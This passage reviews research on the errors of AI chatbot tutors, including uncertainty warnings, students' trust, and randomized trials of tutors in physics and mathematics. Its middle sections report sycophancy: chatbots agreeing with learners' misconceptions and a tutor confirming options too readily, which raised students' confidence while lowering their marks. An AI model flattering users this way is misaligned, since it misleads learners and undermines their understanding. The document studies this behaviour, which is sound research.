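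Chatbots usually sound confident, and their answers are often long. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, a follow-up to the statistics study, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a chatbot, one that gave shorter answers and one that constantly expressed uncertainty. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors involving a logical fallacy, perhaps because a faulty step is easier to see with less text around it. The shorter answers did not lead learners to consult other sources more.

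The chatbot that always expressed uncertainty reduced the number of wrong answers that learners adopted, but had mixed effects on how much they learned. A warning on every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong, so learners who respond by trusting the chatbot less will also reject some of its correct explanations. Li and colleagues conclude that the expressions of uncertainty have to be more credible, and that learners need something to keep them working on the material when they stop using the chatbot.

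Wording that varies with the model's confidence might be more useful. In a study described by UC Irvine (2025), people were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure", more confident in those that began with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the model wrote that it was sure. They were also more confident in longer explanations. The study was not specifically about learners. Wording that reflects the model's confidence helps only if that confidence matches its accuracy, and Reid and Galloway found that ChatGPT's often did not.

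*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, examines the effect of warnings when a tutor makes natural errors. In spring 2024, 199 students in a computer science course used a tutor based on GPT-4 for an assignment on databases. They first answered a question alone and then revised their answer with the tutor's help. The question had five options, any number of which could be correct. The tutor often gave poor explanations, which the researchers had not planned.

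After using the tutor, students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1, but their confidence in their answer rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. With 199 students, the loss is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the tutor agreed too readily when students asked whether a particular option was correct.

For some students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check it. These students lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for the others. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), so it is suggestive at best. The researchers also had some students in both groups read the tutor's full instructions beforehand. Their marks fell about as much as everyone else's, but their confidence rose less.

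Some students noticed that the tutor was inconsistent. One complained that it "told me one thing then corrected itself" and no longer knew what to believe. Others wanted the instructor to guarantee the tutor's answers so that they would not be responsible for its mistakes.

A warning can also change how students use the same tutor. *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports a classroom experiment with a different set of 252 learners. The researchers told some school students that a mathematics tutor might make mistakes, and these students asked it for more hints than students who received no warning. This shows that they paid attention to the warning, but not that they became better at finding errors, since the extra hints came from the tutor they had been warned about.

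### Chatbots that agree with a misconception

Learners sometimes include their own misconceptions in their questions, and a chatbot may agree with the misconception. GPT-4 did this when dos Santos suggested an upward force on a roller-coaster cart.

Researchers call this tendency to agree too readily sycophancy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested its effect on 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning. Each participant had to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with an agreeable chatbot and the other with a corrective one. The misconceptions were the participants' own, and both chatbots, which used GPT-4.1, received a note of any that appeared in a question. The researchers also instructed the agreeable chatbot to support the user's view.

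With the corrective chatbot, participants achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program's predictions. With the agreeable one, they achieved 5%, which is not distinguishable from no improvement. A similar share of their questions was misconceived in both conditions, and they relied on the two chatbots about equally. But they spent 47% of their working time following unhelpful advice from the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% for the corrective one.

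Before and after each task, participants rated how sure they were that 12 statements about the program were true or false. The corrective chatbot made them less sure of their wrong beliefs, while the agreeable one had no significant effect on those beliefs. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, so the corrective one mainly changed how sure participants were of their beliefs.

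Seventeen of the 24 participants (71%) did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and on average they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. Some who had noticed a difference attributed it to their own prompts. Frequent users of language models seemed less affected by the agreeable chatbot, although they were no more likely to notice its agreeableness.

Correction did not always work either. One participant refused to believe the corrective chatbot's statement that a program was overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that do not carry over to new data). The participant ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because of it.

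The comparison probably makes an ordinary chatbot look better than it is, because a separate model with access to the solutions had identified each misconception for the corrective chatbot. A tutor with an answer key could have similar help, but a student using ChatGPT for physics homework normally would not. The sample was also small, and individual results varied widely.

### What physics students believe and what they do

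Students use chatbots even though they know chatbots can mislead them. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues surveyed physics majors at Virginia Tech, nearly all in their first year. Of the 52 who answered every question before a lesson on language models, 79% agreed that these models solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy. But 58% agreed that a model's help can give them false confidence, and 63% agreed that using one to generate solutions makes them less likely to develop conceptual understanding.

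Even so, 60% used a model at least once a week for hints, 58% for conceptual explanations and 50% for solutions. Just over half said they got solutions from a model more often than was best for their learning. The most common reasons for using one were convenience (71% agreed) and deadlines (65%). Only 15% thought a model was more helpful than an instructor or teaching assistant when they were stuck.

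*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes a similar split among eight students, who trusted human experts more but relied more on AI. They found AI easier to reach and could ask it questions without fear of judgement. Students who say they distrust chatbots may therefore still absorb many of the chatbots' errors.

An exercise in the Virginia Tech lesson showed that students can overestimate their understanding even when the explanation they receive is correct. Students used a chatbot of their choice to learn how the pitch of a sound changes when the listener moves towards a stationary source. Nearly all solved a problem of this kind correctly, and most rated their understanding at 7 or more out of 10. They then tried a problem in which the source moved instead, using their notes but no chatbot, and most got it wrong.

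A moving listener and a moving source need different formulas. If the source emits a frequency f and the speed of sound is c, a listener who approaches at speed v hears f(1 + v/c). If the source approaches at speed v instead, the listener hears f/(1 − v/c). At half the speed of sound, the first formula gives 1.5f and the second gives 2f. Many students were confident in their wrong answers and did not see the mistake until someone explained the difference. The exercise had no comparison group that learned from a teacher or a textbook, so it does not show that chatbots are worse in this respect.

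After the lesson, 88% of respondents agreed that help from a model can leave them with false confidence. Fewer students answered this survey than the first, and because it was anonymous, the researchers could not match each student's answers across the two. Some of the rise in agreement may therefore reflect who chose to respond.

An earlier field study, *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), also found that students can still answer incorrectly after receiving a correct explanation. Students followed an early version of ChatGPT in about 52% of interactions, but only about half of those attempts led to a correct answer. Some students misread a partly correct reply or applied it without checking. One student asked for the formula that relates heat to entropy, received the right one, and still gave a wrong answer.

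## Trials of chatbots as tutors

Learners miss many of a chatbot's errors, so it is safer to stop the errors from reaching them. Designers can give the chatbot a correct solution to every problem, or have a person check each message before the learner sees it. Researchers have tested both kinds of tutor in randomized trials. Others have counted chatbots' errors in ordinary lessons and practice exams.

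Many of the trials report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. An advantage of 0.2 SD would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. In randomized evaluations, human tutoring has an average effect of about 0.3 SD, according to the evidence review in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026).

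### Prepared solutions in a physics course

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a tutor built on GPT-4 for a Harvard physics course with 194 students. The researchers put detailed step-by-step solutions in the tutor's prompt instead of relying on GPT-4 to solve the problems. In the first week, one group studied surface tension at home with the tutor while the other covered the same material in an active-learning class, where students work on problems with an instructor's guidance. The groups swapped the next week for a lesson on fluid flow.

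The median score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 in class. After adjusting for earlier physics scores and other differences, the researchers estimated the tutor's advantage at 0.63 standard deviations, or 0.73 to 1.3 with a method that allows for students who reached the top of the scale. The median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with about 60 minutes of learning in class. In the preprint's abstract, the researchers wrote that students learned "more than twice as much" with the tutor. They changed this to "significantly more" in the abstract of the published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025).

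The analysis includes 174 final tests from the classes but only 142 from the tutor lessons. If students who struggled at home were more likely to skip the test, the tutor would look better than it was. Students also took the test right after the lesson, so it does not measure how much they remembered later.

The main published evidence that the explanations were good is a survey in which 83% of the students who responded rated them at least as highly as explanations from the course's human instructors. But students can rate a wrong explanation highly if it is fluent, and the Göttingen students gave high ratings to the language of ChatGPT's wrong answers. No group used the same tutor without the solutions, so the trial cannot show how much they contributed. Kestin told The Hechinger Report, an education news site, that other developers had supplied answer keys with less success. He credited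 the teaching design, which included instructions to keep replies to a few sentences and reveal one step at a time.

A second physics study, *aiPlato* (Dange, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), followed students in a mechanics course at the University of Texas at Arlington who could use an AI homework tutor for extra credit. Frequent users scored about 0.81 SD higher on the final exam than infrequent users, after adjustment for earlier grades. The study did not randomly assign students, and keen students may both use a tutor more and study more in other ways. The researchers say that their result does not establish a cause. Two of them list the company that makes the tutor as an affiliation.

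### A mathematics chatbot with and without solutions

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial of two versions of a GPT-4 chatbot with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Each class practised mathematics problems with one of the chatbots or with only their notes and textbook. All the students then took an exam without help.

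The first version, GPT Base, worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Its prompt contained the problem and an instruction to help the student. The prompt for the second version, GPT Tutor, also included a teacher-written solution, a teacher-written list of common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the full solution. One problem was to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Tutor's prompt included the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and a note that students might take the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3.

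During practice, students without a chatbot earned 28% of the marks on average. GPT Base raised this by 14 percentage points and GPT Tutor by 36. On the exam, students who had practised without a chatbot averaged 32%. Those who had used GPT Base scored 5.4 percentage points lower, a relative drop of 17%, or about 0.19 SD. Those who had used GPT Tutor scored 0.4 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about −0.11 to +0.08 SD, which rules out both a large benefit and a large loss.

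GPT Tutor, the guarded version, removed the harm but did not improve learning, even though its users thought they had done better on the exam. The trial cannot show which safeguard was responsible, because GPT Tutor was given both the solutions and an instruction to withhold them.

### Wrong explanations and copied answers

GPT Base could have harmed learning by teaching students false mathematics, or by giving them answers that let them skip the practice. In the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers tried to separate these two explanations by sending GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of cases and made arithmetic errors in 8%.

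These errors had a clear effect on practice scores. On a problem that GPT Base always got right, the estimated gain was 36 percentage points, about the same as with GPT Tutor. On a problem where GPT Base's method was always wrong, students did no better than those without a chatbot, and probably worse. Arithmetic errors lowered scores about as much as errors of method, although they should have been easier for students to catch. Bastani and colleagues conclude that many students were simply copying.

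Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. If wrong explanations had taught students false methods, students should have lost the most marks on exam problems that resembled the ones GPT Base got wrong. The researchers found no significant effect of this kind when GPT Base made errors of method, and only weak evidence of one when it made arithmetic errors. In their messages, users of GPT Base mostly asked for answers, which also suggests copying. Copying may have limited the harm from false explanations, because a student who takes only the answer does not learn the faulty method behind it.

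The exam figures are less decisive than the practice figures. Errors account for about 2 points of the 5.4-point loss when each error type's estimated effect is multiplied by how often it occurred. The other 3.5 points would have been lost even on problems the chatbot always got right. Neither part is distinguishable from zero at the usual threshold. GPT Tutor's users also did somewhat worse on exam problems that matched the ones where GPT Base used a wrong method, although GPT Tutor had the solutions, so those problems may have differed in other ways. Copying is the better-supported explanation, but errors could still have caused part of the loss.

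### Tutors who checked every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by a team from Google and the mathematics platform Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. The trial used LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash trained further for teaching. When a pupil chose a wrong option on a multiple-choice question, LearnLM received the question, the pupil's answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. It then drafted messages to guide the pupil, and a qualified teacher approved, edited or replaced each one.

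Ninety-one pupils received only prewritten hints, and the other 74 had live chats. Each chat was randomly assigned to either a human tutor working alone or a human tutor supervising LearnLM.

| Outcome | Hints | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered any later question on the topic correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
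| Answered the first question on the next topic correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points on the next topic is about 0.13 SD by a common conversion. The lead's 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so a small disadvantage is possible. The researchers estimate a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better. Some tutors said they had learned new ways to question pupils by reading LearnLM's drafts. If they used these methods when tutoring without LearnLM, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage.

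Tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. They later reviewed the 926 drafts they had edited or replaced, and found five factual errors, or about one for every 720 drafts overall. The true number could be higher, because the review did not include the drafts approved unchanged.

Most of the supervisors' edits did not correct errors. About 44% adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood, and about 20% changed the tone. Since there were so few known errors, supervision may have done little to improve accuracy in this trial. LearnLM had an easier task than a chatbot answering an open physics question, because it was given the question, the wrong answer and the probable reason for it. No pupils used LearnLM without supervision, so the trial could not measure the benefit of supervision.

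### Khanmigo in 18 middle schools

Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, a chatbot on the exercise website Khan Academy that gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers. No person checked its messages before they reached students. Over the two school years from 2024 to 2026, they randomly chose grades within 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades continued with their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and practice software.

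The programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 SD per school year, and by 0.08 SD in the second year. These averages include students who had left the remedial sessions. The estimated effect was 0.14 SD for a student who took part for the whole second year.

Khan Academy practice without a chatbot has produced similar gains, and students rarely used Khanmigo for help. Although 96% tried it, the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of students' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the structured practice probably produced most of the gain. Most students saw too few of Khanmigo's explanations for errors to have had much effect, so test scores from this trial provide little information about the explanations' accuracy.

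In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students to use practice software with or without AI support that appeared after they made mistakes. Students with the support were more often right on their next attempt after a mistake, but they worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. On a test a week later, the most encouraging result came when the software also required students to master each step before moving on, but the gain was only marginally significant and mostly on material they had practised.

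### Guided questions and written explanations

In the experiment with the newest model, *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) based every form of help on the same correct answer. They recruited 400 American adults online who could not set up a simple equation for the length of a fence. Each person tried three practice problems. In one, 500 feet of fencing encloses a rectangular yard except for a 10-foot gate, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, and someone who forgets the gate writes 2x + 2y = 500.

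After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second also read a prewritten explanation, and a third received an additional explanation of their mistake from Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the fourth group, Gemini had the correct equation and the prewritten explanation but withheld the answer and asked guiding questions.

People in the fourth group resolved 64% of their errors during the chat. On end-of-session test questions like those they had practised, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who read explanations. The researchers had predicted no advantage. With about 100 people in each group, and without adjustment for earlier differences, the 95% interval would run from almost zero to nearly half a standard deviation. The guided sessions took nearly twice as long, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time.

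Neither type of written explanation reliably did better than the correct equation alone. A correct explanation may therefore add little for a learner who only reads it, at least on short problems like these. The explanation may matter more for conceptual physics questions, which have no equation to check against.

The table shows the trials on a common scale, with the figures for the Turkish school and the UK trial converted from the published results.

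| Trial | Model or tutor | Basis for correct answers | Compared with | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | GPT-4 | Prepared solutions | Active-learning class | +0.63 |
| Turkish mathematics, GPT Base | GPT-4 | The model alone | Notes and textbook | −0.19 |
| Turkish mathematics, GPT Tutor | GPT-4 | Prepared solutions | Notes and textbook | −0.01 |
| UK mathematics | LearnLM | Prepared explanations and human checks | Human tutors | +0.13 |
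| Tennessee mathematics | Khanmigo | Left to Khan Academy | Usual remedial sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Online algebra | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Prepared equation and explanation | Written explanations | +0.24 |

The tutors can't be ranked by these effects, because the comparison groups and tests were so different. The Harvard and online experiments tested people on the material soon after they had a lesson on it. The Tennessee figure comes from broad tests over a school year, where gains are harder to produce. The two rows for the Turkish school allow a fairer comparison, since both chatbots used the same model and their students had the same lessons and exam.

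### Errors despite supplied solutions

A correct solution in the prompt does not guarantee a correct explanation. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) checked GPT-4's feedback on a mock exam in introductory statistics at the University of Munich. For each of the 38 exercises, GPT-4 received the task, the correct answer, the marking guidelines and the student's answer. About 7% of the 2,389 pieces of feedback contained an error. The 70 students received about 34 pieces each, so an average student would have seen two or three with errors.

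The errors ranged from small technical slips to misleading explanations of a concept. Herklotz and colleagues counted anything that might confuse a first-semester student, a broader standard than factual error. However, one researcher screened all the feedback and a second checked only the items the first had flagged, so the count excludes any errors the first researcher missed.

The Munich error rate is about 50 times the published rate for LearnLM, but the two chatbots had different tasks. LearnLM mostly asked short questions about a known wrong option. GPT-4 had to judge and explain whatever a student had written, and a model solution is not enough to determine whether an unexpected answer is also right or where its reasoning failed. The models and the definitions of an error also differed. Physics homework often resembles the Munich exam more than Eedi's multiple-choice questions, because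 students can reach an answer in several valid ways.

The prepared solution can also be wrong. Physicists have found many answer keys with errors in published benchmarks, and a chatbot given a faulty key might tell a student that a correct answer is wrong.

### Chatbots in ordinary use

Many teachers now give a chatbot their own instructions and share it with their students. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EduWild*, analysed 900 conversations that students and other intended users had with 35 such chatbots in higher education between February 2025 and July 2026. Most of the chatbots ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and 91% had at least one reference file attached, such as a syllabus or textbook. Two researchers coded samples by hand, and a language model calibrated against human judgement coded the full set.

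Incorrect content appeared in 10.1% of conversations. A typical conversation had about seven messages, roughly half of them from the chatbot. An error rate of about 3% per chatbot message would produce the 10.1% figure if errors occurred independently. Only four of the chatbots covered science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the five busiest accounted for more than half of the conversations, so these rates may not apply to physics.

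The chatbot failed to follow the teacher's plan far more often. It skipped a step its instructions required in 53.8% of conversations and overloaded the user with information or questions in 37.1%. A tutor that explains a solution before asking for the student's attempt may spoil the exercise, much as GPT Base did in Turkey, even if everything it says is correct.

A tutor can also fail by leaving a learner's mistake uncorrected. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026), 23 German children aged 9 to 13 talked to Gemini 2.5 Flash while sharing their screens as they programmed in Scratch, a language made of visual blocks. Gemini received the task but no solution. In an earlier pilot, the researchers tested Gemini themselves on 24 programs with typical mistakes. Of its 124 replies, 15.3% contained a factual error, and 4.8% diagnosed a mistake that did not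 exist. Of the 51 replies that concerned an existing mistake, 15.7% did not address it.

In the classroom, Gemini missed existing mistakes in 61.5% of 603 such replies. It could overlook the same mistake in several replies, so this figure isn't the share of mistakes it missed. In the pilot, the researchers had started each conversation by describing the mistake, whereas the children spoke briefly and mostly answered Gemini's questions. Gemini therefore had to find more of the mistakes by reading the screen, and this kind of visual reading also caused errors on physics tests. The pilot also took place in a quiet room and used an earlier version of the model.

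Jacobs and colleagues cite an earlier study of a voice tutor for programming that used an OpenAI model from October 2024. The tutor gave incorrect feedback in 119 of 416 cases (28.6%), even though it received the learner's code and the program's output. The pilot and classroom results show that a tutor can look much more dependable in tests by adults who already know the mistake than it is with children.

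### Errors by human tutors

Human tutors make mistakes too, so a chatbot's error rate is more informative when compared with theirs. The UK trial compared pupils' results with the two kinds of tutoring, but it counted factual errors only in LearnLM's drafts, not in what human tutors wrote when working alone.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) compared mathematics help written by ChatGPT with help written by human tutors. The 274 participants learned somewhat more from ChatGPT's help, but the difference was not statistically significant. Similar gains do not show that the help was equally accurate, because learners can benefit from help that contains a mistake, as those who received flawed feedback did in the experiment by Steinbach and colleagues.

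Studies that directly compare the accuracy of written feedback from language models and humans have had mixed results. Herklotz and colleagues describe programming studies by Phung and colleagues in which experts rated a language model's feedback as more correct than human feedback. They also describe a study by Steiss and colleagues in which the model's feedback on essays was no better than human feedback on accuracy and other qualities. Neither result shows how often human or chatbot physics tutors make false statements in conversation. Measuring that would require blind grading of transcripts from both.

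### Safeguards with and without a test

These studies tested few of their safeguards separately. The Turkish trial tested two together, and Asher and colleagues did not vary whether the tutor was given the correct answer. To measure the effect of supplied solutions alone, researchers would need to give two groups the same tutor but supply it with solutions for only one group. They could test supervision similarly by sending some drafts to learners unchecked, at least where the risk is low.

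Liu and colleagues tested extra instructions that told teachers' chatbots to follow the required steps, explain their role and keep their replies manageable. They randomly assigned 200 college students to use ten of the chatbots with or without these instructions. With the instructions, the average number of targeted failures per conversation fell from 1.41 to 0.49. The largest drops were in asking too many questions and giving too much information, so the total does not show whether false statements became less common. The researchers measured the chatbots' behaviour but not what students learned.

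Other precautions have only been recommended or used routinely in a study. Jacobs and colleagues limited the children's sessions to about 45 minutes, kept a teacher in the room and showed a video explaining that Gemini could be wrong. They had no comparison group without these precautions, and nine of the 23 children still said they trusted Gemini's answers to always be correct. Herklotz and colleagues recommend careful prompts and regular checks of the feedback. Kestin and colleagues recommend using an AI tutor to introduce material before class, which leaves class time for harder problems with a teacher. The teacher could then correct false explanations, but their trial did not test whether teachers would notice them.
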